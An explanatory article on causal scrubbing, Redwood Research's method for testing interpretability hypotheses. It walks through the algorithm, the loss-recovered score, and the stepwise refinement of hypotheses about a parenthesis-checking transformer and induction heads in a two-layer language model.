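# Hypothesis refinement in causal scrubbing

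## How causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis, and what refining one means

Causal scrubbing is a method from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, for testing explanations of how a neural network produces some behaviour. The main post, *Causal Scrubbing*, appeared on the forum LessWrong on 3 December 2022 with an appendix and two posts of results. Its authors are Lawrence Chan, Buck Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt, Nate Thomas, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, Jenny Nitishinskaya, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and Ansh Radhakrishnan. Hypothesis refinement means revising a proposed explanation of the network's behaviour, usually to make it more detailed, and testing it again to see how much of the network's performance remains under the test.

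A neural network is a large arrangement of simple arithmetic operations whose constants come from training. On a given input, each part of the network produces a number or a list of numbers, called its activation. The loss measures how badly the network predicts the correct answers, and training reduces it. Both of Redwood's test cases are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and processes them in layers. Within each layer, parts called attention heads move information from one position in the text to another.

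Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network runs. By 2022 the field had many proposed explanations but no common way to check them. One group, studying where a language model stores facts, replaced the activations of the relevant neurons and found that the model behaved as though it believed the edited fact. Anthropic's paper on induction heads (attention heads that help continue a repeated sequence), in the Transformer Circuits Thread, used six lines of evidence to make what it called a circumstantial case. Many papers used some form of ablation, which means disabling part of the network and measuring the damage. But *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft of the causal scrubbing sequence by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, points out that ablations are naturally suited to showing which parts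 matter, not what information each part handles.

Checks of this sort are slow because somebody has to understand both the explanation and the behaviour, and then use judgement. The problem gets worse with larger models, subtler effects and bigger research teams. Redwood wanted something closer to property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a property a program should have and the computer generates cases that might break it.

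### The algorithm

To generate such cases, a computer needs the explanation in a precise form. Redwood Research defines a hypothesis as a triple (G, I, c). The graph G represents the network's own computation. Its nodes are operations, and its arrows show which results feed into which. G includes the calculation of the loss, so each input includes its correct answer. Researchers may redraw G, for example by combining operations or splitting one into a sum, provided it still gives the same result on every input in the dataset. The interpretation I is usually a much smaller graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand. The correspondence c matches each node of I to a different node of G, and wherever I has an arrow, G must have one between the matching nodes.

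The test checks that whenever two inputs give the same value at a node of I, the network can use the corresponding activation from either input. This is a weaker claim than "this activation represents that feature", because c doesn't specify how an activation encodes the value of the corresponding node in I.

The main post illustrates this with a toy network that receives three numbers and a label, True or False. Three parts of the network, A, B and C, feed into a fourth, D. Under the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, B checks whether the second does, and D checks whether at least one of them does. C and the third number are unimportant. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), both with the label True. Since 5 and 8 both exceed 3, the two inputs agree at A, and the test may run the network on (5, 6, 7) with A's activation from (8, 0, 4). At B they disagree, because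 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not, so the same swap at B is forbidden. (It is forbidden even though D's answer would be "yes" either way: the rule compares values at the node where the swap happens.)

Causal scrubbing makes as many permitted swaps as it can in a single run, working backwards from the output to find them. Suppose the run's reference input is (5, 6, 7).

1. The output depends on D, so the algorithm draws at random an input that agrees with the reference on whether either number exceeds 3. Say it draws (8, 0, 4).
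2. D depends on A and B, so the algorithm draws again for each. For A it needs an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the first number, perhaps (9, 1, 2). For B it needs one that agrees with (8, 0, 4) about the second, perhaps (1, 2, 6).
3. C is unimportant under the hypothesis, so its activation comes from any input at all.
4. A should depend only on the first number. The algorithm therefore gives A the 9 from its own input and takes the second and third numbers from yet another random input. It treats B in the same way.
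5. The network computes forward from these pieces, and the algorithm records the loss against the reference input's label.

By the end, D is computed from parts of five different inputs, and B is "no" even though the reference input's second number was 6. This is allowed because A and B have to match the input drawn for D, not the reference input. If the hypothesis describes the network correctly, D is still "yes" and the loss barely changes. If A also responds to the second number, the random value there will disturb it, and the average loss over many runs, called the scrubbed loss, will rise.

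The recursion takes all the unimportant inputs to a given node from the same random draw. Otherwise the result would depend on how the researcher happened to divide the model into nodes, for instance on whether a layer of attention heads is one node or several.

*Causal scrubbing: Appendix* proves that the procedure is the most random one compatible with the hypothesis. The draw at the output comes straight from the dataset. Each later draw picks a random member of the group of inputs that agree with the previous draw. Since the previous draw falls in each group as often as inputs in the dataset do, the new draw also follows the dataset's distribution. Every node of the interpretation therefore receives combinations of values with their ordinary frequencies. Among all ways of choosing inputs with that property, causal scrubbing has the maximum entropy, meaning that it keeps no correlation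 the hypothesis does not call for. One author, reviewing the work later, thought nothing simpler would have worked, because only applying every intervention together gives a single number for the whole explanation. The algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output, so in the worst case computing time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

Resampling ablation replaces an activation with the one that the same part of the network produces on another input. Earlier work mostly set the activation to zero or to its average over the dataset. Redwood objects that calling a part unimportant means claiming that its activation carries no relevant information about the current input, and that a value from a random other input removes exactly that information while preserving the activation's usual range and variation. Zero or the average may be a value that never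 occurs in practice, with unpredictable effects on the loss, and using it also removes variation that the rest of the network may rely on.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) repeats these objections but still uses mean ablation, because in early trials the resampling condition was much harder to satisfy and the loss of faithfulness (how closely an explanation matches what the network really does) seemed tolerable. Resampling has nonetheless become a common alternative to the mean, which *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) attributes to causal scrubbing. The same paper lists the replacement value among the choices that change the outcome but that researchers often leave unstated.

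### The score

A scrubbed loss means little without something to compare it with. Redwood places it on a scale between the loss of the intact network and that of a chosen baseline:

loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − model loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

If the intact network has a loss of 0.2, the baseline 1.2 and the scrubbed network 0.4, the hypothesis recovers 80%. This percentage, which the appendix calls an arithmetic aid, is not a true proportion, because it exceeds 100% when scrubbing happens to improve the network and turns negative when the scrubbed network does worse than the baseline.

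The baseline, the loss that counts as 0%, differs between the two experiments, so 85% in one is not equivalent to 85% in the other. For the parenthesis checker, the baseline is the loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. This is worse than the loss from sensible guessing with no knowledge of the input, because the network still makes confident predictions that are now unrelated to the answers. For the language model, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* sets 0% at the loss when only the induction heads receive unrelated text.

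The score also compares averages rather than individual outputs. The authors chose this because some of what a network does is noise, and requiring every output to match would force the researcher to explain the noise too. A reader of the appendix objected that two very different functions can have the same average loss. The authors agreed but replied that matching every output would not guarantee a correct explanation either.

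### Refining a hypothesis

The sequence has no fixed name for what a researcher does with these scores. In the main post, Redwood Research describes starting with a hypothesis broad enough to fit the network's behaviour easily, then making its claims more specific step by step while monitoring how well each version still explains the behaviour. The phrase "hypothesis refinement", which is more a description than a defined technical term, appears once, in passing, in the write-up of the parenthesis checker. The induction experiment has headings from "Refined hypothesis 1" to "Refined hypothesis 4", and Chan and colleagues wrote in their draft of using the method to "evaluate and refine" an explanation.

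"More specific", however, can be defined fairly exactly. The appendix suggests treating a hypothesis as a rule that determines, for any activation and any two inputs, whether a swap is allowed. A new hypothesis is more specific than an old one if it allows all the same swaps and some additional ones. In the toy example, a cruder hypothesis might include only D and not specify how the network computes it, in which case A and B always receive the same input. A hypothesis with separate nodes for A and B lets the algorithm draw them from different inputs, so it is at greater risk of failing the test. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* similarly says that the more specific hypothesis makes more mechanistic claims and permits more extreme interventions.

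A researcher can also make a hypothesis more specific without realizing it. Suppose four activations are unimportant, two of them feeding one node and two feeding another. The algorithm could take all four from one random input, use one input per pair, or use a separate input for each. All three are reasonable experiments, but more independent draws mean more swaps and a more specific hypothesis. Redwood uses one input per pair by default.

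Making a hypothesis more specific is one of three ways to revise it that Redwood's researchers distinguish in their write-up of the parenthesis checker. They expect each to affect the score differently.

- Specificity: the researcher narrows down which features of the input matter to some part, or spells out how the part computes its result. More swaps become legal, and the score generally falls unless the added detail is exactly right.
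- Accuracy: the researcher changes a feature to match the network better. If A's real threshold were 4 and not 3, correcting it would stop the algorithm from swapping A's activation between inputs that begin with 4 and 8, and would let it swap between 4 and 2. Done correctly, this should raise the score.
- Comprehensiveness: the researcher brings in a pathway that the old hypothesis dismissed, such as C in the toy network, or restricts the swaps at some node. Fewer swaps remain, and the score should generally rise.

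Comprehensiveness thus undoes specificity, at least as far as the count of swaps goes, and a researcher who wanted nothing but a high score could get one by conceding that everything matters. A hypothesis that treats the whole network as one unexplained block permits no swaps inside it and recovers 100% of the loss. So a rising score is good news only if the hypothesis has not become vaguer in the meantime, and a falling one may be a fair price for detail. (The expected directions are also only tendencies; the parenthesis checker supplies a case where added detail raised the score for bad reasons.)

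Judging whether the gain in loss recovered was worth the specificity given up would require a numerical measure of specificity, and there isn't one. The definition by swaps can rank two hypotheses only when one permits every swap the other does. After a correction like the change of threshold above, each version allows swaps that the other forbids, so neither counts as more specific. The authors write in the appendix that they prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but that defining this preference is out of scope. Asked how to reward specific explanations, they answer "We don't know" and admit they had not thought about it much. They tentatively suggest an entropy budget. Every swap that a hypothesis forbids makes the algorithm's draws less random, and the budget would limit how much randomness a hypothesis may remove. The appendix gives a formula for the entropy of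 the scrubbed inputs, but neither of the two experiments reports this figure.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) later tried to measure something similar in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They work in causal abstraction, a neighbouring framework that also swaps activations between inputs, and they start from the same difficulty, that a model of the network with no internal structure is trivially faithful. They measure a hypothesis's strength by the number of inputs it explains using some internal structure, and plot this against faithfulness, the share of swaps after which the network and the simplified model give the same output. They found a trade-off between strength and faithfulness both in a version of GPT-2 small trained to add three numbers and on a second task in logic. Combining several simple models, each responsible for some of the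 inputs, gave stronger hypotheses at every level of faithfulness. This method quantifies both properties, but its measure of strength is how many inputs an explanation covers, whereas a researcher refining a hypothesis in Redwood's manner mostly wants to know how much detail the explanation gives about each input.

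## A transformer that checks parentheses

Redwood's first test case is a small transformer that classifies a string of up to 40 parentheses as balanced, like `(())`, or unbalanced, like `)`. Chan and colleagues picked the task because a simple algorithm can solve it, so they could focus on finding a complete explanation and checking it carefully. The network has three layers with two attention heads each. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer. Each head can attend in both directions along the string, and the network produces its classification at a marker before the first parenthesis.

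The training data mixed random strings with harder ones that other models had misclassified. The experiments use only the random strings, 26% of which are balanced. On these, the network has a loss of 0.0003 and an accuracy of 99.99%. It does poorly on the harder strings, and the experiments exclude them mostly for convenience, since a behaviour is more difficult to explain when the network has only partly learned it.

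### The proposed algorithm

One way to solve the task is to read the string from right to left and track the nesting depth, adding one at each `)` and subtracting one at each `(`. In a balanced string, the depth ends at zero, which means that there are equally many of each symbol, and it never goes negative, which would mean that some `(` has nothing to close it. The string `)(` has equally many of each symbol, but its depth goes negative at the first step.

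In earlier, unpublished work, the team had studied the network by other means and come to believe that it does something close to this, though it seems to use proportions instead of a running count. Let p be the share of open parentheses between a given position and the end of the string. A string passes the equal-count test if p is exactly 0.5 at the first parenthesis, and it passes the depth test if p is at most 0.5 at every position. The heads that handle the equal-count test also check separately whether the string starts with (, although this is redundant because a string that starts with ) must fail one of the other two tests.

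The team assigned the steps to parts of the network as follows.

- Head 0.0 computes p at every position. It spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and everything to the right, and writes nearly opposite values for ( and ), so the average depends on the mix.
- The MLPs of layers 0 and 1 (the parts of a transformer that process each position on its own) turn p into test results.
- Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the equal-count result from the first parenthesis to the marker.
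- Head 2.1 checks that the depth test passed at every position and writes its verdict at the marker.

### From 88% to 72%

Chan and colleagues turned this account into a series of formal hypotheses. Two of them, 2a and 3a, add detail to different parts of 1b, and the last combines them. The 0% mark is the loss with shuffled answers, 4.30.

| Version | Claim | Kind of revision | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
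|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 test for equal counts; head 2.1 tests depth | Starting point | 88% | 88% |
| 1b | Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also test for a ( at the start | Accuracy | 93% | 91% |
| 2a | 1b, plus where heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | Specificity | 88% | 87% |
| 3a | 1b, plus a separate depth test at each position for head 2.1 | Specificity | 77% | 85% |
| 3b | 3a with an adjusted proportion | Accuracy | 84% | 88% |
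| Combined | Both branches in full | Specificity | 72% | 82% |

To test 1a, the algorithm draws a reference string and takes the outputs of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from two other strings that match the reference on the equal-count test. It takes the output of head 2.1 from a string that matches the reference on the depth test, and everything else that feeds directly into the answer from a random string. The scrubbed network is strongly biased towards "unbalanced", with a loss of 0.25 on unbalanced strings and 1.31 on balanced ones.

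The missing check explains much of this lean towards "unbalanced". When the reference string is balanced, 1a allows the algorithm to take head 2.0's output from `)()(`, which has two of each symbol. But head 2.0 also responds to the `)` at the start, so its output pushes the answer towards "unbalanced". Version 1b forbids this swap because it requires the two strings to agree on a combined test, which a string passes if it has equal counts and a `(` at the start. It also allows some new swaps, since the output may now come from `)()(` when the reference string has unequal counts. If the heads had responded only weakly to a `)` at the start, these new swaps would have raised the loss on unbalanced strings. Instead, that loss fell to 0.18, while the loss on balanced strings halved to 0.65.

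The 88% figure did not reveal the mistake because the equal-count test and the combined test disagree only on strings that have equal counts and start with ), so most of the swaps that 1a permits are harmless. The researchers knew where to look because they had already plotted how each head influences the answer. They concluded that causal scrubbing does not visibly penalize a claimed feature that correlates strongly with the true one, and they expected all of their claims to be slightly wrong in this way. One technique they recommend is to run two experiments that differ only in whether a single component is scrubbed, to see which swapped-in strings do the most damage.

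Version 2a adds the claim that heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on what head 0.0 computes at the first parenthesis and on whether that parenthesis is open. Adding this claim lowers the score by five points. As a control, the team replaced head 0.0's output along these paths with its output on a random string, and the network still recovered 84%. The control shows that head 0.0 has some effect here, but a correct claim about this head raises the score by only about four points over the control.

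Step 2b further specifies how head 0.0 encodes p. If the head writes one fixed vector for ( and another for ), its output should be about p times the first plus (1 − p) times the second. The two vectors point in almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.995. The team split the head's real output into this prediction and an error term, then let the algorithm swap the error freely between strings. The score stayed at 88%, so the error seems to matter little on these paths.

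The largest single drop, 16 points, comes when 3a divides the input of head 2.1 by position. Each position now gets its activation from a different string, which has to agree with the string drawn for head 2.1 only on the depth test at that position. This experiment is unusually harsh because head 2.1 detects a failure at any position, so one misleading activation among up to 40 can flip its output. If each activation hypothetically had a 3% chance of being misleading, about 70% of 40-symbol strings would contain at least one. The loss on balanced strings rises to 3.61, which corresponds to a probability of less than 3% for the right answer.

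Some of the misleading activations have an identifiable cause. The definition of p assumes that head 0.0 ignores everything to the left of the current position, and in fact it pays some attention there. Write b for the share of its attention that goes to the left, which the team measured for each position and string length. The adjusted proportion is

adjusted p = b × (share of open parentheses to the left) + (1 − b) × p

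In the string ((((), half the parentheses from the fifth symbol to the end are open, so p is 0.5 at that position and the old test passes. If b is 0.2, the adjusted value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the new test fails. Under 3a, the algorithm could insert the activation from this position into a run with a balanced reference string, where it would give head 2.1 a signal of imbalance. Version 3b forbids that swap. The score rises from 77% to 84%, and the improvement is on the balanced strings.

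A change like this could have broken the algorithm, but the paper includes a proof that the revised tests still classify every string correctly. At the first parenthesis nothing lies to the left, so b is zero and the equal-count test does not change. In a string with equal counts, half of the parentheses are open, so if more than half are open on one side of a dividing point, fewer than half are open on the other. The measured b is always smaller than the left part's share of the string, so the adjusted proportion gives the right part more than its ordinary weight. The adjusted proportion therefore exceeds 0.5 exactly when p does. On strings with unequal counts the two depth tests can disagree, but those strings fail the equal-count test anyway.

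The same correction made no significant difference when the team applied it to 1b, where the loss went from 0.30 to 0.33. It helps only once the hypothesis treats the positions separately, so the order of revisions can affect whether a good one looks worthwhile.

Combining 2b and 3b gives 72%, with a loss of 1.22, roughly the sum of the losses of the two parts. Small errors that were barely noticeable in the coarse versions added up as the hypothesis became more detailed. The hypothesis may also be missing at least one pathway. Head 2.0 pushes towards "unbalanced" on about half of the strings that fail only the depth test, although on the team's account it has no information about depth. The team had early evidence that head 1.1 detects some of these failures and passes that information on, but they left that pathway out of the hypothesis.

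### Comparison with a constant guess

One of the authors later pointed out in a comment that 1.22 is worse than the loss of a model that ignores its input. Since 26% of the strings are balanced, a model that always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

−(0.26 × ln 0.26 + 0.74 × ln 0.74) ≈ 0.57

This is about 87% on the table's scale (calculated from the published losses; the percentage itself is not published). Only version 1b is clearly better. Versions 1a and 2a are about the same, and the other three are worse.

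The author defended the result by arguing that the network is very confident and scrubbing preserves the spread of its outputs, so each mistake adds a lot to the loss. The author predicted that rescaling and shifting the scrubbed network's outputs to suit the dataset would give a much lower loss than the constant guess. The accuracy figures lend this some support: the combined hypothesis gets 82% of answers right, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%. But nobody reported trying the rescaling, and the author conceded that the comparison should have been in the original post. Tao Lin, who wrote the project's software, was not persuaded. Lin had no objection to measures on which a model can do worse than the constant guess, but thought the authors shouldn't expect anyone else to care about such numbers without very extensive justification.

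### When more detail raises the score

Versions 3c and 3d extend 3a with more detail, and both recover more than the 77% that 3a does. The input to head 2.1 at each position is a sum of terms from earlier parts of the network. Under 3a, all the terms at one position come from the same string. Under 3c, only the three terms from attention layer 0 and the two MLPs matter. Each of these comes from a separate string that passes or fails the depth test as required, and the rest come from a random string. This recovers 84%. Under 3d, the three terms come from the same string and only the rest are drawn separately, which recovers 81%.

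Misleading activations again explain this. A string can pass the depth test at some position and still produce an activation there that head 2.1 treats as a failure. When the terms of the sum come from several strings, that activation is sometimes diluted until it has no effect. Redwood Research describes the general effect, in which splitting a noise term into two halves and drawing them independently reduces the total noise, because an average of two samples varies less than one sample. The network then appears to perform better than it really would.

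The paper does not accept the gain, because a hypothesis that allows the terms to come from different strings also allows them to come from the same string, which is experiment 3a. If 3c were true, it should pass both experiments.

A researcher acting in bad faith could gain far more from the same weakness, as an invented game in the appendix shows. A model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled code that it cannot compute. In easy mode a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" scores 0. The best policy is to guess in easy mode and decline in hard mode, which averages 0.25 points when both modes are equally common. Suppose the researcher proposes the false hypothesis that the model outputs the correct answer in hard mode. Causal scrubbing may then replace a hard input with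 any input that has the same output under the hypothesis, and half the time this is an easy input on which the model guesses that answer. The scrubbed model therefore earns 10 points on half of the hard inputs. It does slightly worse on the easy ones, but its average rises to about 2.6.

Redwood Research doubts that any efficient procedure could reject every false explanation the way a proof checker rejects every faulty proof. It proposes letting an adversary add structure to the hypothesis, an idea it credits largely to the Alignment Research Center (ARC, a nonprofit). If an addition changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis leaves out something important. Against 3c, the adversary would require all the terms at each position to come from the same string, and the score would return to 77%.

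Combining the two sides' claims requires an operation that Redwood calls a join. The join of two hypotheses permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it. Each node in the joined interpretation graph holds a pair of values, one from each original. This works if the two graphs have the same shape, or can be made to match by adding nodes that do nothing. But the adversary needs the same freedom to redraw the network's graph that the team used in 2b, when it split a head's output in two. It may be impossible to combine two such redrawings, and then nobody knows how to form the join. ARC had worked on essentially this problem for some time without solving it.

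### Tests on computations with known answers

Nobody knows for certain what the parenthesis checker computes, so a surprising score could reflect a flaw in the hypothesis or in the method. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer and colleagues (2023) used Redwood's code on small computations they had written themselves. The first adds four digits in a fixed order, and 24 hypotheses cover all the possible orders. The method did well on this test. The scrubbed loss was zero for the true order and for the harmless variant that swaps the first two digits, and it grew with the number of steps a hypothesis got wrong.

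Causal scrubbing cannot tell which computation a single node stands for if several give the same results, a limit that refinement can address. In another test, the program compares 1/x with 1/y, and the hypothesis has a single node that compares y with x. The two comparisons always agree for positive numbers, so the hypothesis recovers everything, even though the program never compares y with x directly. One commenter added that causal scrubbing can still distinguish between, say, two sorting algorithms, because a hypothesis that divides one of them into several nodes should fail on a network that runs the other.

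Scheurer and colleagues consider a third result more serious, because the hypothesis is wrong about the outputs too. The input is a list of numbers whose last entry is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the correct answer is the sum. The program computes the sum and then adds 2 by mistake, so its error is always 2. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter, which lets the algorithm replace that entry at random.

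- In 25% of cases a −1 replaces a +1. The result drops by 2, which cancels the mistake, and the error is 0.
- In 25% of cases a +1 replaces a −1, and the error is 4.
- In the remaining 50% the entry keeps its value, and the error stays at 2.

The average error is 2, the same as for the intact program. Shuffled answers give an average error of 6.0, so the false hypothesis recovers 1 − (2 − 2)/(6 − 2), or 100%. The authors call this cancellation, and they expect it mainly where the original model performs badly, because only then can swaps improve its answers. Swaps can improve almost nothing in the intact parenthesis checker, which has a loss of 0.0003. Its false gains arose instead because scrubbing had already done damage that further swaps could partly undo.

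Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual examples, which Redwood's researchers told them they had begun to do. A commenter suggested averaging the size of the change in loss on each example, regardless of direction. In the offset program, this average would be 1 instead of 0, so the hypothesis would no longer look perfect.

Buck Shlegeris proposed choosing the swaps that make a hypothesis look worst, out of all those it permits. He thought this was equivalent to letting an adversary join a second hypothesis to the first. Another commenter replied that an adversary who could dictate each replacement would be stronger than one who could only add structure. The offset program supports this reply. After any join, the draws still contain −1 and +1 at their usual frequencies, so the average error remains 2 and the false hypothesis goes undetected. An adversary who always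 inserts +1 raises the average error to 3 and lowers the score to 75%. But one of the post's authors noted that a worst case probably gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

There is also a case for keeping the average, because it is often what researchers want to explain. They may want to know, for instance, why a model does well on held-out data so that they can predict whether it will do well elsewhere. Redwood's objection to explaining noise applies here too, since random interference inside the network is irrelevant to that prediction. A critic in the same discussion disagreed about what can safely count as noise. A leftover piece of memorization may be harmless on average in one dataset but ruin the model's performance on another, and a researcher who had dismissed it as noise would not predict the failure.

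## Induction heads in a two-layer language model

Redwood's second test case is a small language model that predicts the next token of ordinary web text. No short algorithm solves that task, so the team tried to explain only the part of the model's performance that comes from its induction heads. They turned the existing standard account of how such heads work into a hypothesis, found that it recovered about a third of the heads' effect, and revised it five times.

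### The standard account

Suppose a text mentions "Mr. Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs. Durs". The model receives the surname as three tokens, "D", "urs" and "ley", so a good prediction after the second "urs" is "ley". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two attention heads in different layers can produce this prediction. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of the first "ley" records that "urs" came just before. An induction head in the later layer attends from the second "urs" to that position and copies "ley" into the prediction.

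An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at every position, each of which is a vector (a list of numbers). It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and a closer match gets a larger share of the attention. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by these shares. In the example, the query at the second "urs" encodes "urs" itself. The key at the first "ley" encodes the token before it, and the value there encodes "ley".

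The team's first hypothesis, which it called naive, was that the induction heads' queries and values come only from the embedding, the vector that represents a token when it enters the network. Under this hypothesis, the keys come only from what the previous-token head copies from the position immediately before.

### The model and the baseline

The model has two layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. The team looked at attention patterns on sample text and chose head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads. On some tokens, head 0.0 attends to the current token or to the marker at the start of the text instead of the previous token.

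The team measured the loss only after certain tokens. For each token A, it compared two simple ways of predicting what follows: general statistics on which tokens follow A, and the same statistics adjusted towards whatever had followed A earlier in the same text. The team included A if the adjustment improved predictions on average. It did not check whether induction helped in each case, because, as Redwood Research explains, it also wanted to learn how the model decides when to use induction.

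On these examples, the intact model has a loss of 0.160. When the two induction heads receive an unrelated text while the rest of the model receives the real one, the loss rises to 0.213. Every percentage in the experiment is a share of this 0.053 gap.

The hypotheses are also simpler than those for the parenthesis checker. They specify which paths carry the useful information, but not what the information means. The one exception is in the last revision, which includes a feature comparable to "equal counts". Otherwise, the interpretation is the network's graph without the arrows assumed to be unimportant. The team paired each text with one other random text and fed the other text into every removed path.

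### From 35% to 91%

Tested separately, the naive claim about values recovers 90%, the one about keys 79% and the one about queries 51%. Tested together, they recover 35%. The team was not very surprised. Some of the researchers who wrote Anthropic's induction paper apparently were not either, since they guessed roughly the right figure when the team described the experiment to them.

The low score is compatible with Anthropic's evidence, because Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. On these sequences, the head attends to the token that followed the current one last time and makes that token more likely. The essay *some common confusion about induction heads* points out that induction is one of the few useful strategies on such text. A head might do something more complicated on natural text and fall back on induction when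 nothing else works.

The revisions gave these results. The last column uses the categories from the parenthesis checker, although the team did not classify its steps this way.

| Version | What changed | Queries | Keys | Values | Together | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% | Starting point |
| 1 | Typical attention of all layer 0 heads counts | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% | Comprehensiveness |
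| 2 | Last three tokens count for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% | Comprehensiveness |
| 3 | Four layer 0 heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% | Comprehensiveness |
| 4 | Three of them treated as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% | Mainly specificity |
| 5 | Unusual tokens distinguished for head 0.0 | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% | Comprehensiveness |

From version 1 onwards, the separate shortfalls for queries, keys and values add up almost exactly to the combined shortfall. In version 2, for instance, they are 13, 9 and 3 points, and the combined hypothesis falls 24 points short. The team could therefore tell fairly directly from the separate scores which path to work on next.

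The first revision accounted for the many layer 0 heads that attend substantially to the current token. These heads transform the token predictably, so the induction heads could have learned during training to use the transformed version as well as the original. The team therefore let information about the current token reach the queries and values through any layer 0 head, and did the same for the keys with the previous token. They still took the layer 0 attention patterns from the unrelated text, so the induction heads could rely on how much a layer 0 head typically attends to a position, but not on how that attention varies with the text. The revised hypothesis explained the values almost fully, scoring 97%, and raised the combined score to 62%.

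Queries and keys remained the weak points, possibly because the induction heads match more than one token. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" match, which is better evidence of a repetition than "urs" alone. Version 2 lets queries and keys use the current token and the two before it, which raises the score to 76%. Of the sets of positions the team tried, this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much larger language model, also use the tokens before the current one.

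The third revision corrected a flaw in how the test treated certain heads. Heads 0.2 and 0.5, and to some extent 0.1, often attend almost entirely to copies of the current token anywhere in the text. At the last "Democratic" in one passage, for example, head 0.2 also attended to every earlier "Democratic". In layer 0, a head's values depend only on the tokens, so attending to an identical token elsewhere gives the same output as attending to the current one. But an attention pattern from an unrelated text peaks where that text repeated itself, and those positions hold other words in the real text. Scrubbing the pattern therefore destroyed a very regular output. Version 3 stops scrubbing these three heads and the previous-token head, and recovers 91%.

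Each of the three revisions lets more information through by forbidding swaps that the previous version allowed, so the hypothesis is weaker at 91% than it was at 35%. The experiment showed that the naive account leaves a lot out and roughly where the missing information flows, but after the revisions, the claim about the four intact heads is little more than that they matter.

### Giving up five points

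The team was satisfied with 91% but wanted a more specific hypothesis that recovered a similar amount. Under version 4, heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 behave, for the purpose of forming queries, as if they attended only to the current token. As in step 2b of the parenthesis checker, the team split each head's output into a prediction and an error term. The prediction was what the head would produce if it attended only to the current token, and the team took the error term from the unrelated text.

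The combined score fell from 91% in version 3, which left the three heads unexplained, to 86%, but the new claim about queries accounts for only about one point of the drop. For the keys, the team returned to the stricter treatment in version 2, which scrubs the attention of all the layer 0 heads, and the score for the keys fell from 97% to 91%. Compared with version 2, the new account of the three heads raises the score for the queries from 87% to 97% and the combined score from 76% to 86%. Redwood Research presents the 86% version as its result in the main post and says that a hypothesis this precise would have been much harder to reach, and to trust, with ad hoc methods alone.

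An optional fifth version addresses the remaining loss in the keys. Head 0.0 does not always attend to the previous token. This model splits the apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips both and attends to "I". At a full stop, it attends to the current token more than usual. The team wrote a short rule that marks a position as atypical if the previous token is part of certain quotation marks or is "a" or "an", or if the current token is a full stop or "to". The algorithm may then take head 0.0's attention at a position only from a text where that position has the same status, typical or atypical. This raises the keys from 91% to 94% and the total to 89%.

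The rule is crude. After "a" the head tends to attend two tokens back, while at "to" it attends to the previous token, but the rule puts both in the same class. The team kept it this way for simplicity. Like the first three revisions, this one forbids some swaps, but it also specifies when they are forbidden. Version 5 comes within two points of version 3 and describes the behavior of the layer 0 heads in much more detail.

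### The same heads under a stricter measure

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment at Redwood on a model of the same description, again with 0.0 as the previous-token head and 1.5 and 1.6 as the induction heads. Path patching is a special case of causal scrubbing in which a hypothesis only lists the important paths, and the first experiment's hypothesis was nearly of this form. The new experiment covered every token, not just those where induction tends to help, and averaged the size of the change in loss at each token, so that increases and decreases could not cancel out.

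Under this measure the standard account explains 28.2%. Adding paths through all the layer 0 heads at the relevant positions brings it to 48.6%, and widening the window to three tokens brings it to 55.2%. The revisions rank in a similar order to before, but their scores are lower. The change of measure doesn't account for the whole drop, because the original team had already noticed that testing on all tokens lowers the score.

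To find out what was missing from the hypothesis, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined individual tokens where head 1.5 behaved differently after patching. One article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the intact model predicts "Folk" by induction, while the patched model is worse at induction and so has a lower loss on "Jazz". Averaging the loss over tokens would have counted this in the hypothesis's favor. More often, the patched model did worse on words that had already appeared, such as "Newport", even when there was no matching sequence to continue.

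They concluded that head 1.5 also does something they call parroting, which means it makes a token more likely to be predicted simply because that token has already appeared. The three-token hypothesis left about 24% of the baseline error on text selected because induction helps there, but about 54% on text where copying an earlier token helps for any reason (both calculated from the published errors). Parroting requires head 1.5 to recognize a token from its own position, not only from the one before it. Adding the paths for this to the hypothesis raised the score to 73.5%.

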